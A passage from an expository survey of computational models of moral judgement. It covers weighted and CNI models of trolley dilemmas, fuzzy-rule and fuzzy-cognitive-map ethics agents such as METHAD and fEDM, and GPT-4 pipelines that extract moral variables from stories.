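| Deed | +4.17 | +1.46 |
| Consequences | +1.21 | +2.93 |

The deed mattered most in the syphilis story, while the consequences mattered most in the hijacking story, so no single set of weights fits both. Dubljević and colleagues attribute this difference to the stakes, which they call low in the syphilis story. But syphilis can be fatal, and the stories differ in many other ways. For example, the husband has no control over whether he is infected, whereas the instructor's choice may determine whether the passengers live.

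The components also interacted. In the first experiment, 525 participants judged every version of the syphilis story. Telling the truth raised the rating by about 4.0 points for an unfaithful husband whose fears proved right, and by 5.2 for a loyal one. In the hijacking story, for an instructor who wanted the jewels, calming the thief raised the rating by 2.2 points when the passengers died, but by only 1.2 when they survived.

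These interactions are real but small. In the second experiment, adding every interaction raised the variance explained from 47% to 51% for the syphilis story and from 34% to 35% for the hijacking. Simple addition therefore captures most of what these three variables can explain within one story. The weights don't transfer from one story to another, which is a larger problem than leaving out the interactions.

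A study of queue-jumping dealt with this by adding a layer between the facts and the verdict. Its model, called a SEP-net, has three kinds of variable. Scenario variables describe the situation, such as someone at a deli who wants to ask the cashier for a new spoon. Evaluation variables record the consequences people expect, such as how much the others in the queue would lose, or what would happen if everyone did the same. The preference variable is the verdict on whether jumping the queue is OK.

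The researchers used 301 participants' answers about jumping the queue in 25 situations at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. No simple rule fitted the answers, including "never jump the queue" and "jump it only if you don't want what the queue is for". The estimate of what would happen if everyone jumped the queue was most strongly related to the verdict, while the benefit to the person jumping it had no clear effect.

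In one version of the SEP-net, each evaluation variable in effect contributes the verdict that most participants with a similar estimate gave for that situation. The model predicts the majority verdict, and the location can break a tie. This version predicted verdicts slightly better than XGBoost, a widely used machine-learning method. A second version, built from support vector machines (a standard type of classifier), did much better than a single support vector machine, which suggests that the extra layer helps. The small advantage over XGBoost is less meaningful because the researchers left the competing methods at their default settings. They also appear to have chosen which variables to connect using the whole data set, including answers on which they later tested the model.

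### The CNI model

Someone who refuses to push the man may care little about the five, follow a rule against killing, or dislike intervening in anything. The standard dilemma cannot separate these explanations, because all three lead to the same answer. Gawronski and colleagues introduced the CNI model (consequences, norms, inaction) in 2017 to estimate the three influences separately.

The method needs four versions of each dilemma. In two, a norm forbids the act, as when a doctor considers giving a patient a lethal drug to save others. In the other two, a norm requires the act, as when the doctor could stop a colleague from giving the drug. In each pair, acting does more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other.

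The model treats each answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability *C*, the person follows the consequences. Otherwise, with probability *N*, she follows the norm. If neither decides the matter, she chooses inaction with probability *I*. This gives the following chances of acting, with an example in which *C* is 0.2, *N* is 0.5 and *I* is 0.6:

| Norm | Acting does more | Chance of acting | Example |
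| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forbids the act | Good | *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 0.36 |
| Forbids the act | Harm | (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 0.16 |
| Requires the act | Good | *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 0.76 |
| Requires the act | Harm | (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 0.56 |

A researcher calculates *C*, *N* and *I* from the observed percentages. Better consequences raise the chance of acting by 0.2 under either norm, so *C* is 0.2. Changing the norm raises it by 0.4, which equals (1 − *C*)*N*, so *N* is 0.5, and *I* can then be calculated from the same percentages. The model therefore assumes that better consequences raise the chance of acting by the same amount under either norm, and it would fit the data poorly if they didn't.

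When Gawronski and colleagues gave participants a distracting mental task, the participants' answers changed. In the model, this change appeared as a stronger preference for inaction, with no drop in sensitivity to consequences. Greene's theory predicts such a drop because it holds that accepting a sacrifice takes deliberate effort.

In 2020, Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin argued that a preference for harmful inaction over harmful action is part of what makes a judgement deontological, so the model shouldn't treat it as a separate process. They also objected that the analysis assumes participants accept the researcher's labels. A participant who thinks the colleague is right to give the drug has a moral reason not to stop him, but the model counts her answer as a failure to follow the norm.

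The estimates also depend on the assumed order of the steps, which cannot be tested with these data. If people consider the norm before the consequences, the same four percentages give an *N* of 0.4 and a *C* of 0.33, instead of 0.5 and 0.2, and the fit is equally perfect. Comparisons between groups can still be informative if the order is the same for everyone, but the figures alone don't measure how much anyone cares about norms or consequences.

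### Dual-process theory and the missing variables

In Greene's dual-process theory, a fast emotional response competes with slower reasoning. In an early experiment that supported the theory, participants took longer to accept a "personal" harm, such as a push, than to reject one. Consistent with the theory, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain area involved in emotion, accepted such harms more often than other people.

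Christensen and Gomila (2026), in *Rethinking Moral Judgment*, argue that the dilemmas in Greene's early work were too uneven to support his conclusion. The dilemmas differed in whether the harm was intended, whether the victim would have died anyway and whether the agent gained from the harm, and nobody had balanced these features across personal and impersonal cases. A 2009 reanalysis by McGuire and colleagues found that the key difference in response times disappeared once they removed dilemmas in which hardly anyone accepted the harm.

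Christensen, Gomila and others published a more carefully controlled set of dilemmas in 2014, together with people's ratings of them. They varied four features:

- whether the harm was personal or impersonal;
- whether it was instrumental (a means) or accidental (a side effect);
- whether the victim would otherwise have lived;
- whether the agent benefited or only other people did.

These four features have two values each, which makes 16 combinations, though Christensen and Gomila mention eight. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("I don't do it") to 7 ("I do it"), and all four features affected their answers.

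The difference in response times that Greene had reported did not appear. For both personal and impersonal harm, participants answered quickly when they clearly rejected or clearly accepted the harm, and were slowest near the middle of the scale. A weighted model predicts the same result if people take longer when the two sides are nearly balanced. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in Moral Machine data, where respondents took longest over the dilemmas for which the model's probability was closest to 0.5.

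Christensen and Gomila conclude that slow answers indicate conflict rather than reasoning about consequences. This is a good objection to inferring the type of process from speed, but it doesn't show that there is only one process, since two evenly matched processes would also take longer to reach a verdict.

In an experiment by Ugazio and colleagues, disgust made participants less willing to do harm, whereas anger made them more willing. A model with a single input for emotion would miss this difference. It would need to represent which emotion a person feels, and perhaps towards whom, because people who are angry at a reckless plant manager may be readier to sacrifice him than an innocent bystander.

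If a model leaves out a variable that affects people's judgements, it can give the wrong weight to the variables it includes. Suppose that in every story where the agent uses someone as a means, the agent also saves his own life. If the model has no variable for self-interest, its weight for using someone as a means will be too large, because it will also reflect people's disapproval of selfishness. The model's judgement of a bystander who uses someone as a means but has nothing to gain will then be too harsh.

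Adding every plausible variable is impractical because each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of versions of a story. Four features produce 16 versions, and eight produce 256. Agrawal and colleagues calculate that even a simple description of the Moral Machine dilemmas allows more than 11,000 three-way interactions. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) argue that any reasoner with limited resources faces a similar trade-off, because the more people and relationships it represents, the less far ahead it can trace the consequences. A driverless car whose brakes have failed may have time only to count the people in front of it, while a hospital committee with a week to decide can also find out who stands to gain and whether the patient would have died anyway.

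## Agents that reason with fuzzy moral variables

A fuzzy agent is a program that describes its situation with linguistic variables and applies if-then rules to them. The values of a linguistic variable are words, each true to a degree. Several rules can apply at once, each to a different degree, so the program must also combine conflicting results into one verdict. Two rules are enough to illustrate this in the trolley cases.

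### Two fuzzy rules for the trolley cases

Let permissibility run from 0 to 100, and take these two rules, invented for illustration:

- the harm rule: if the harm is serious, and the agent does it, and the plan uses someone as a means, then permissibility is low (20);
- the rescue rule: if the ratio of lives saved to lives lost is large, and the plan does not use anyone as a means, then permissibility is high (80).

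The program first turns facts into degrees, a step engineers call fuzzification. Suppose a ratio of lives saved to lives lost starts to count as "large" at 2 and is fully large at 7 or above. The ratio of 5 in the trolley cases is then large to degree (5 − 2) / (7 − 2) = 0.6. The designer must choose the other degrees too. Suppose one death is serious to degree 0.9. Suppose also that pushing the man is doing harm to degree 1, but diverting the trolley is doing harm only to degree 0.7, because the bystander redirects a threat he did not create.

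Next, the program works out how far each rule applies, or "fires". As before, "and" takes the smallest degree and "not" subtracts from 1. The program then combines the results (aggregation) and turns them into one number (defuzzification). The weighted average does both at once, by counting each rule's output in proportion to how strongly the rule fires:

| | Switch | Footbridge |
| --- | --- | --- |
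| The harm is serious | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The agent does the harm | 0.7 | 1 |
| The plan uses someone as a means | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The ratio is large | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Harm rule fires at | min(0.9, 0.7, 0.1) = 0.1 | min(0.9, 1, 0.9) = 0.9 |
| Rescue rule fires at | min(0.6, 1 − 0.1) = 0.6 | min(0.6, 1 − 0.9) = 0.1 |
| Permissibility | (0.1 × 20 + 0.6 × 80) / 0.7 ≈ 71 | (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80) / 1 = 26 |

With a cutoff of 50, the program permits the diversion and forbids the push, as most people would expect. Other cases show some odd features of the rules.

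If pushing the man would save a million people, the ratio is large to degree 1. The rescue rule still fires only at 0.1, because the push uses the man as a means, so the score stays at 26. These rules contain no exception for catastrophes. A designer might add a third rule that permissibility is high (80) if the act prevents a catastrophe. When that rule fires fully, the score rises to (18 + 8 + 80) / 2 = 53, which only just permits saving a million people, because the harm rule still lowers the average. To let a catastrophe override the prohibition, the designer has to add "and the act does not prevent a catastrophe" to the harm rule. The harm rule then stops firing, and the score is 80.

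The program fails in a different way on Kamm's case with five people on each track. The ratio is 1, so the rescue rule does not fire. The harm rule fires at only 0.1, but because no other rule fires, it alone determines the average, which is 20. Diverting the trolley therefore scores worse than pushing the man to save five. If the designer had set the degree for "means" to 0, neither rule would fire, and the program would have to divide 0 by 0.

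Taking the minimum also makes the program ignore most of its inputs. In the switch case, the degree to which the bystander does the harm could be anything from 0.1 to 1 without changing the score. Multiplying the degrees instead would give every variable some influence. The scores would then be about 74 and 24, so the choice of method makes little difference for this pair.

The defuzzification method can matter more. Many fuzzy systems represent "low" and "high" as curves instead of single numbers, cut each curve off at the height its rule fires, and take the centre of the combined area (the centroid). Another common method, the mean of maximum, uses only the output with the highest degree, so in this example it would give 80 for the switch case and 20 for the footbridge.

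### Fuzzy cognitive maps

A fuzzy cognitive map is a network of concepts joined by arrows. Each arrow has a weight that shows how strongly one concept raises or lowers another. According to *Fuzzy cognitive mapping in participatory research and decision making*, "fuzzy" refers to these weights, which can stand for words such as "low" or "very high".

*Rule based fuzzy cognitive maps and natural language processing in machine ethics* (Omari and Mohammadian, 2016) presents a fuzzy cognitive map for a patient with liver cancer who wants a transplant. He would have a 5–15% chance of being free of cancer a year later, and two physicians refuse to put him on the waiting list. Five of the map's eight nodes are principles of medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm), justice and veracity (honesty). The other three are "avoid killing", "patient health" and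 "treatment".

The program starts with every node at 1 and repeatedly updates them all. In the first round, "treatment" receives 0.7 from autonomy, 0.6 from beneficence, 0.6 from patient health, 1 from "avoid killing" and −1 from justice, for a total of 1.9. An S-shaped function converts this total to 0.87. After several rounds the values settle, with treatment at 0.94 and justice at 0.09, and Omari and Mohammadian conclude that the program should set justice aside and favour the transplant.

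The arrows largely determine this result in advance. Four nodes lower justice and none raises it, so with these weights justice can't rise above 0.5 after the first round, whatever values the program starts from. It is also unclear whether the answer is right. Omari and Mohammadian call it ethically acceptable, but they also write that refusing the transplant would be the most appropriate action, because livers are scarce. They tested the program only on this case. They discuss a moral version of the Turing test, in which a judge compares a machine's decisions with a person's, but did not run one.

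The "avoid killing" node seems to combine killing and letting die. Its name suggests a variable for doing harm, but its arrow pushes the map towards treatment, as if refusing a transplant were a way of killing the patient. Physicians who refuse one are letting the cancer take its course.

### METHAD

Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, built a larger map called METHAD, short for Medical Ethics Advisor. It has 54 arrows and takes twenty inputs, including how much a treatment would lengthen the patient's life or improve its quality, how likely these effects are, and how much risk the patient is willing to take. The patient's capacity to decide has four levels, from "not capable" to "fully capable". From these inputs the map calculates values for beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy, and then a final number between 0 (strongly against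 the treatment) and 1 (strongly in favour). Meier and colleagues left out justice because they did not want to choose between rival theories of how to distribute medical resources.

A genetic algorithm set METHAD's weights. It starts with random sets of weights, keeps those that produce answers closest to the reference answers, recombines them and adds occasional random changes. The reference answers were for 69 cases taken from textbooks and other collections. Where a source gave no answer, the team's ethicists decided what a hospital ethics committee would most likely recommend.

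METHAD agreed with these answers in 92% of the cases it had learned from and 75% of the cases it had not seen. An output counted as agreeing if it fell on the same side of 0.5 as the correct answer, so 0.55 agreed with a correct answer of 1, but 0.45 disagreed with a correct answer of 0.6. In the unseen cases, outputs differed from the correct answers by 0.23 on average.

METHAD did worst when a competent patient refused a very beneficial treatment, as when a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion. Its scores for treating such patients against their will were 0.3 to 0.6 too high. In most of the training cases, patients wanted the treatments that had large benefits and few risks, so the program rarely had to weigh a patient's wishes against the benefits of treatment. Meier and colleagues reduced the error by adding variations in which the patient's refusal decides the case.

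*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes METHAD as giving advice on starting, continuing or withdrawing treatment. Withholding or withdrawing treatment was the largest category of training cases, with 14 of the 69. Yet none of the inputs that Meier and colleagues describe records whether the doctor would do harm or let it happen, or whether someone would be used as a means. METHAD considers one patient at a time, so it does not need to assess whether harming one person would help others.

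### Risk rules for a care robot

Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, use if-then rules about words, as in the trolley example. Their framework, fEDM (for "fuzzy ethical decision making"), first grades a risk and then picks an action to reduce it. In their example, a care robot brings a competent patient her medicine, and she refuses to take it. The robot has two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of her illness and one for her mental condition. Trapezoidal curves, which have a flat top where the word fits completely, turn each score into three terms. The rules then give the risk of physical harm:

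| Severity | Mental condition good | Average | Bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |
| Medium | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| High | Medium risk | High risk | High risk |

The robot accepts her refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium, and tries again at once if it is high. Human experts write the rules and give each one a certainty factor between 0 and 1 to show how strongly they believe it.

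The right-hand column jumps from low risk to high. If a patient in a bad mental condition has an illness halfway between low and medium severity, the low-risk and high-risk rules fire equally, and the centroid is likely to land in the middle, at medium risk. The robot would then try again later, although neither rule recommends that. This may be a sensible compromise with medicine, but averaging is riskier when the middle option is worse than both extremes, as when a car averages "swerve left" and "swerve right" and drives straight on.

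Dyoub and Lisi want the robot to carry out its task appropriately by keeping risks low, and they explicitly do not try to say what is morally permissible. Their rules therefore need no variable for doing harm or for using someone as a means. In *fEDM+*, Dyoub and Lisi (2026) later labelled each rule with the principles behind it, such as autonomy or beneficence. They also compared the robot's choices with what a patient advocate, a clinician and a hospital ethics board would expect.

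### Fuzzy norms

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) starts from a rule for a robot in a nursing home. The robot should open the curtains when a user asks, unless she is undressed. If she is highly distressed, it should open them even if she is undressed.

The user herself decides what counts as dressed. In the main example, a top counts for 0.4, trousers or a skirt for 0.5, a dress for 1 and socks for 0.1, and the threshold is 0.8. The robot adds up the highest degree from each category of clothing, so a T-shirt and trousers make her dressed (0.9), while extra pairs of socks add nothing. (The algorithm, as printed, counts equal degrees only once. A user who gave tops and trousers 0.5 each would therefore count as undressed while wearing both.)

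To estimate distress, the robot grades the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. Its rules lead to low (0.2), medium (0.5) or high (0.8) distress, and it combines the rules with the same minimum and weighted average as in the trolley example. In the published example, the score is 0.635, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains even if the user is undressed.

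The fuzzy part of Assadi and Inverardi's method only measures distress, although they present the method as a way to resolve ethical dilemmas. An ordinary yes-or-no rule settles the conflict between the user's privacy and her distress, and under that rule high distress always overrides privacy. They tried the method only on this example and don't show the arithmetic. They also write that fully implemented and validated fuzzy systems for ethical decisions remain unexplored.

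Here are the four systems side by side:

| System | What it grades | Who set the degrees or weights | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omari and Mohammadian's map | Ethical principles, patient health | The designers, adjusted by a comparison of texts | One case |
| METHAD | Benefits, risks, capacity to decide | A genetic algorithm, from 69 cases | Agreement with ethicists and textbooks |
| fEDM | Severity, mental condition, risk | Experts | Agreement with experts' expectations |
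| Fuzzy norms | Clothing, distress | The user, medical sources and the designers | One example |

None of these agents distinguishes doing harm from allowing it, or represents using someone as a means. They grade duties, benefits, risk and distress, mostly for a single patient whom the agent is trying to help. They show that a program can apply fuzzy rules to ethical questions, but not whether graded versions of "does the harm" and "as a means" would work.

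### Where the degrees come from

The score of 71 for the switch case depends on the designer's decision to treat a ratio as completely large once it reaches 7. If that threshold were 17, the ratio of 5 in this case would be large to degree 0.2, and the score would be 60. With a threshold of 62, the score would be 40, and the program would forbid the diversion in the same case. A critic can fairly say that the designer determined the verdict by choosing the threshold.

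The best reply is to redraw the curves and check which verdicts change. The diversion scores at least 50 as long as the line reaches 1 at a ratio of 32 or lower. The push scores between 20 and 26 wherever the line ends. The verdict on the diversion therefore depends on the meaning of "large", while the verdict on the push does not. This test does not show that either verdict is right, but people can use it to identify which curve is worth arguing about.

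Another reply is that the people affected can choose the curves. This works when the user chooses them for her own clothes, because the rule is meant to keep her comfortable. But a bystander should not get to decide how serious a stranger's death is, so this would not work for "serious".

Designers can also borrow curves from science, but a curve made for one purpose may not suit another. Citing medical advice, Assadi and Inverardi count a heart rate from 90 to 153 as medium for a 40-year-old and anything above 180 as high. Those figures match a common exercise formula, which puts the maximum heart rate at 220 minus age and the target at 50% to 85% of that maximum. On this scale, a heart rate of 120 is fully "medium", even for a frightened woman lying in bed.

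Learning the weights from cases, as METHAD does, removes some of the designer's discretion. But the weights then reflect whatever the cases have in common, including that most of the patients happened to want the beneficial treatment. Zakaria (2026), in *A human-centric fuzzy decision support system for medical diagnosis*, describes the same trade-off in diagnosis. Maps with weights fixed by experts are often too rigid, while maps that learn only from data may depart from relations that make clinical sense. Zakaria lets experts correct the learned weights, which brings back some of the subjectivity that learning was meant to remove.

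### Degrees of truth and moral doubt

A permissibility of 26 depends on how well the case fits the words in the rules and on what the designer decided should follow from that. It is not a 26% chance that the push is permissible, because vagueness is different from moral uncertainty. A philosopher might be 60% confident in the doctrine of double effect, which forbids the push, and 40% confident that only the number of deaths matters, in which case the push is permissible. She thinks there is a 40% chance that it is permissible, though each theory gives a definite yes or no. A good argument could change her estimate to 0% or 100%, but it would not change the score of 26.

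fEDM mixes the two when it multiplies the degree to which a rule's conditions hold by the rule's certainty factor. Suppose that an illness is "high" in severity to degree 0.6 and the experts are certain of the rule. The result is 0.6. It is also 0.6 if the illness is completely "high" and the experts believe the rule only to degree 0.6. Only in the second situation could the robot's makers learn more by consulting other experts.

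An average can also hide a conflict. In the trolley example, the score is 50 when both rules fire fully, which means there are strong reasons on both sides, but it is also 50 when both fire at 0.1, which means there are hardly any reasons on either side. A program could distinguish these cases by reporting how strongly each rule fired as well as the final score.

Assadi and Inverardi defend the use of degrees with an example about clothes. In winter, a user is more likely to be wearing socks than a sundress, but only the sundress would leave her fully dressed. They conclude that a robot should reason about possibilities rather than probabilities. The example is a good reason to use degrees, but not to give up probabilities. If the user is under a blanket, the robot needs to know how likely it is that she is dressed, whatever her standard for being dressed.

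METHAD does better here because it takes the size of a benefit and its likelihood as separate inputs. Its output is still ambiguous, since a score of 0.5 could mean either that the treatment is a borderline case or that strong considerations conflict.

### How many rules a program needs

When each input has three terms, every new input triples the number of combinations. Four inputs have 81 combinations, ten have 59,049, and METHAD's twenty would have about 3.5 billion. (Assadi and Inverardi give 243 for their four inputs because they count each combination three times, once for each possible conclusion.) Dyoub and Lisi acknowledge that their rule base may grow in this way and become hard to maintain and check.

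A designer can leave out some combinations, as the two trolley rules do, but then some cases will have no rule, or only a rule that barely applies. A better solution is to combine the inputs in stages. fEDM does this on a small scale: it works out the risk first, then chooses an action mainly from that. If a program combined ten inputs two at a time, it would need nine tables of nine rules each, or 81 rules. However, each stage passes on only a summary of its inputs. If one table merged "does the harm" and "as a means" into "objectionable method", no later rule could forbid using people as means while allowing other ways of doing harm.

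Fuzzy cognitive maps avoid the problem because they use arrows instead of rules, and METHAD needs only 54 arrows. But each node adds up its inputs, so a map cannot easily represent a consideration that should override all others. This may partly explain why METHAD did poorly on cases where competent patients refused treatment, in addition to the shortage of such cases. A rule base could handle them with the single rule "if the patient is competent and refuses, do not treat."

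### Agreement with experts, and two other checks

METHAD and fEDM both count as successful when they agree with experts. Agreement is a reasonable test of whether a program does what its makers intended, but it can't show that the experts are right. It also shows very little if the makers adjust the program until it passes.

The 2026 version of fEDM illustrates the risk. In the first run, the robot calculated a risk of 63% and chose to ask the patient again at once. The clinician expected this too, but the similarity score was 0.81, below the 0.85 the clinician required. The patient advocate and the ethics board wanted the robot to wait, and their scores were both 0.49, far below the 0.75 and 0.80 they required. Dyoub and Lisi suggest raising the certainty factors of some rules, in one case from 0.7 to 0.9. But those factors are supposed to express how strongly experts believe the rules,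 and a failed test is not a reason to believe them more strongly.

They propose a similar repair when the patient advocate wants "accept the refusal" to score above 0.70 for a mildly ill patient. The program gives 0.64, and raising one certainty factor from 0.8 to 0.9 increases this to 0.72. But the calculation leaves out the final rule's certainty factor of 0.88, although their formula multiplies by it. Including it reduces the repaired program's score to about 0.63, which is still below 0.70.

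Using three stakeholders instead of one expert makes disagreements visible, and a hospital could use this to see whose views its robot's choices match. But the standard for validity is low, because the program passes if, for every patient, at least one stakeholder accepts its choice and its ranking of the principles. It would pass if the clinician always accepted both, even if the patient advocate always objected.

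Defenders of fuzzy rules can point out that the rules can be formally verified without relying on anyone's moral opinions. Dyoub and Lisi translate the rules into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from conditions to conclusions whenever a rule applies. They can then follow every possible path to look for missing rules, contradictions, loops and duplicates. This is useful in a large rule base, where a person could easily overlook two rules that conflict.

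Structural verification, however, can't detect a variable that nobody thought of. The original fEDM rules passed, but a later comparison with an expert's model showed that they left out the long-term consequences of refusing the medicine. Dyoub and Lisi also report that no rule labelled "autonomy" conflicts with one labelled "nonmaleficence", but their diagram gives each input only one value at a time, so the check covered only the crisp version of the rules. The robot uses the fuzzy version. In the test run, "try again now" had a degree of 0.81 and "try again later" had 0.49, so rules with both labels probably fired together.

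The other reply is that people can inspect a fuzzy system and see why it reached its verdict. In the trolley example, they can see that the push scored 26 because the harm rule fired at 0.9. The newer version of fEDM also calculates how much each principle contributed. For every rule that supports the chosen action, it multiplies the degree to which the rule fires by the rule's certainty factor, then adds the result to the score of each principle on the rule's label. For example, if a rule labelled with both beneficence and nonmaleficence fires at 0.9 and has a certainty factor of 0.9, it adds 0.81 to each principle's score.

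These scores are only as informative as the labels that experts attach to the rules. If an expert deleted "beneficence" from that rule, the explanation would change but the robot would act the same way. The degrees and rules explain what the robot does, and the labels give the experts' opinion about what justifies them. Even so, a patient who disagrees with the robot can find the rule she objects to, which would be much harder with a neural network.

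### METHAD and ChatGPT

*Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (Meier, 2026) compares METHAD with OpenAI's ChatGPT. METHAD takes up to twenty numbers and returns a single number, such as 0.13 or 0.97. ChatGPT takes a description in ordinary language and replies in ordinary language too. METHAD always makes a recommendation, while chatbots often list arguments and leave the decision to the user.

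METHAD and ChatGPT also differ in how far people can check the reasons behind their answers. METHAD doesn't explain its answers in words, but ethicists can look up the weight of each arrow and judge whether it makes sense. ChatGPT readily gives reasons, but these may not be what produced its answer.

The evidence about ChatGPT's mistakes comes from a 2023 study by Rahimzadeh and colleagues, in which ChatGPT discussed the case of a woman in labour who refuses a caesarean section, although a complication puts her and the baby at risk. It used four principles: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. Meier thinks it handled beneficence and justice well. But it repeatedly confused what the woman wanted with what was medically advisable. It also implied that overriding her wishes for her own sake would be ethically the same as overriding them for the baby's sake as well. Meier believes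 only the baby's interests could justify overriding her, so ChatGPT, like METHAD, had trouble with refusals by competent patients.

Nobody gave the two programs the same set of cases, so this comparison doesn't show which is better. One answer from 2023 also doesn't show how well chatbots handle such cases now, and Meier accepts that later models may not share an earlier model's faults. The differences in what input the programs accept and what people can inspect are more likely to last. Meier would like a tool that gives both a precise verdict and a justification in words, and thinks real decisions are best left to people for now.

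Dyoub and Lisi suggest another way to combine the two kinds of system. fEDM would assess a language model's answers and block those with too high an ethical risk before they reach the user. They have not built this yet. fEDM's rules work on numbers, such as a severity of 7 out of 10, so the combined system would first need a way to extract those numbers from the text.

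## Extracting the variables from written descriptions

Every model described so far starts from values that a person has entered. Omari and Mohammadian's program processed text only to adjust the weights of its map, using latent semantic analysis, a statistical measure of how similar texts are. A language model can read a story and fill in the variables, and a simpler model then computes the verdict. But the writer's choice of a single verb can set the value of a variable.

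### One story, marked by hand

Take this story:

> Nina was holding Paul by the wrist at the edge of a cliff. Her other hand held a rope with three climbers on it, and the rope was slipping. She let him fall so she could get both hands on the rope, and he died.

Someone who fills in the four variables by hand might produce this:

| Variable | Words that bear on it | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the harm a moral matter? | "he died", after a choice that Nina made | Yes |
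| Does the agent do the harm? | "let him fall" | No |
| How many die, and how many live? | "he", "three climbers" | 1 dies, 3 live |
| Does the plan use someone as a means? | "to get both hands on the rope" | No |

Two of these values take some guesswork or reasoning. The reader has to guess whether the climbers survived and whether they would have died otherwise, because those facts aren't in the story. To fill in the last row, the reader has to imagine the scene without Paul. Nina would still have had a free hand, so her plan does not need him. But "she let him fall to get both hands on the rope" has the same grammar as "he pushed the man to stop the trolley", so a program that relied on grammar could easily enter "yes" by mistake.

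If the wording were "dropped him" instead of "let him fall", most readers would change the second row to "yes", although Nina's fingers open in the same way. Neither wording is false. On McMahan's account, she allows the death, because her grip was protection that she provided and had to keep up, but on Quinn's she arguably does the harm, because opening her hand is an action. A program that takes the value from the verb therefore copies the narrator's view.

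With three climbers on the rope, the weighted formula for the trolley cases gives the story a score of 0.75 with "let him fall" and 0.65 with "dropped him", both above the cutoff of 0.5. With only one climber, the scores would be 0.50 and 0.38, and the verdict would depend on the verb. A mistake about whether the man is used as a means has a larger effect, lowering the score for three climbers and "let him fall" from 0.75 to 0.29.

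A designer can avoid some of this by asking the language model for plainer facts, such as what was holding Paul up, who provided it and what Nina did with her hand. The program can then apply its own definition of doing harm.

### Three ways to divide the work

In *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* (2024), Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine combined GPT-4 with models that people can inspect. Their 148 stories come from *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), by Jin, Levine and colleagues, and are about when it is acceptable to break a rule. Some involve jumping a queue, and others involve a stranger who pays Hank to damage a neighbour's property. The rest take place at a summer camp that bans cannonballing into the pool because the splashes would ruin paintings in the art tent next to it. In one of these, a girl cannonballs in to escape a bee that is attacking her.

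They tried three pipelines:

- **GPT-4 picks the features.** It read all the stories about one rule, listed the information that mattered most, and chose a format for each item (yes or no, a scale from −50 to 50, or any number). It then filled in the values for each story in a separate conversation. A linear regression learned how to weight the values so as to match people's judgements.
- **Theory picks the features.** The list came from earlier psychological studies of the same stories. GPT-4 supplied the values, and a regression again learned the weights.
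- **Theory picks the features and computes the verdict.** GPT-4's values went into an existing psychological model instead of a regression. For Hank, this model compares the stranger's payment with the cost of repairing the damage. No such model existed for the pool stories, so there Kwon and colleagues used a regression after all.

Some of the variables were linguistic in the loose sense that their values were words. When asked whether the children in the art tent would get distracted, GPT-4 had to choose from "definitely no", "maybe no", "maybe yes" and "definitely yes", which Kwon and colleagues coded as 1 to 4. This coding makes the step from "maybe no" to "maybe yes" the same size as the others, but nobody checked whether it is.

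The table compares the pipelines with GPT-4 answering directly and with a version in which people supplied the variables' values. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and balances false alarms against misses. The average error is the mean gap between the predicted and actual share of people who found an act acceptable.

| Method | F1 | Accuracy | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 alone | 83.2 | 84.3% | 0.29 |
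| GPT-4 picks the features | 83.6 | 83.3% | 0.10 |
| Theory picks the features | 84.3 | 84.1% | 0.10 |
| Theory picks the features and computes the verdict | 84.3 | 84.1% | 0.11 |
| People supply the values, theory computes the verdict | 88.3 | 88.1% | 0.08 |

These results are now dated, because they used the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Kwon and colleagues stressed a gain of about 20 points in F1, but that was over an older language model. The best pipelines scored only about one point higher than GPT-4 alone, while rewording the question changed GPT-4's own score by about four points. GPT-4 alone also had slightly higher accuracy than the pipelines.

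The pipelines did have a much smaller average error, perhaps partly because their regressions were fitted to people's answers, whereas GPT-4 on its own was given none. A regression can learn from those answers that about 60% of people approve of a certain kind of act, a figure GPT-4 would have to estimate without them.

The pipelines let anyone who disagrees with a verdict about Hank check GPT-4's estimate of what the windows would cost. A newer paper, *Making AI More Trustworthy and Morally Aligned by Integrating Human Cognition*, reports that several language models matched human judgements better when they were restricted to a few features, such as harm, intention and the victim's vulnerability. People also rated the restricted models as more transparent and trustworthy.

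GPT-4's own list of features overlapped considerably with the psychologists' list. But in all these stories, someone breaks a rule by doing something, so they don't test whether a language model can tell doing harm from letting it happen.

### When a mistaken estimate predicts better

The best result in the table comes from using people's estimates rather than GPT-4's. Kwon and colleagues examined this difference using the few features that have a correct value. GPT-4 estimated the cost of Hank's damage well, while people often overestimated it.

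Suppose the stranger pays $1,000 for damage that costs $600 to repair, but people think it costs $1,200. With a weight invented for illustration, let

acceptability = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.002 × (payment − cost))).

Using the true cost gives 0.69, and using the mistaken cost gives 0.40. If people judge Hank by what they believe the damage costs, only the mistaken cost predicts their verdict.

That kind of error need not matter much. If everyone overestimates costs by the same factor, a designer can keep GPT-4's accurate figures and give cost more weight. But in another experiment, the difference between people and GPT-4 was harder to correct. Some villagers want to use a powerful new fishing hook. If a few of them do so, nothing happens, but beyond a certain number the fish die out. The psychological model for this case asks what would happen if everyone who wants the hook used it. GPT-4's estimates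 matched the experimenters' exactly, staying level up to the threshold and then collapsing. People's estimates started to fall before the threshold. With people's values the model's average error was 0.06, and with GPT-4's it was 0.13. (GPT-4 alone had an error of 0.44. Kwon and colleagues call it "completely unresponsive" to the features that matter, which is hard to square with the correlation of 0.66 that they also report.)

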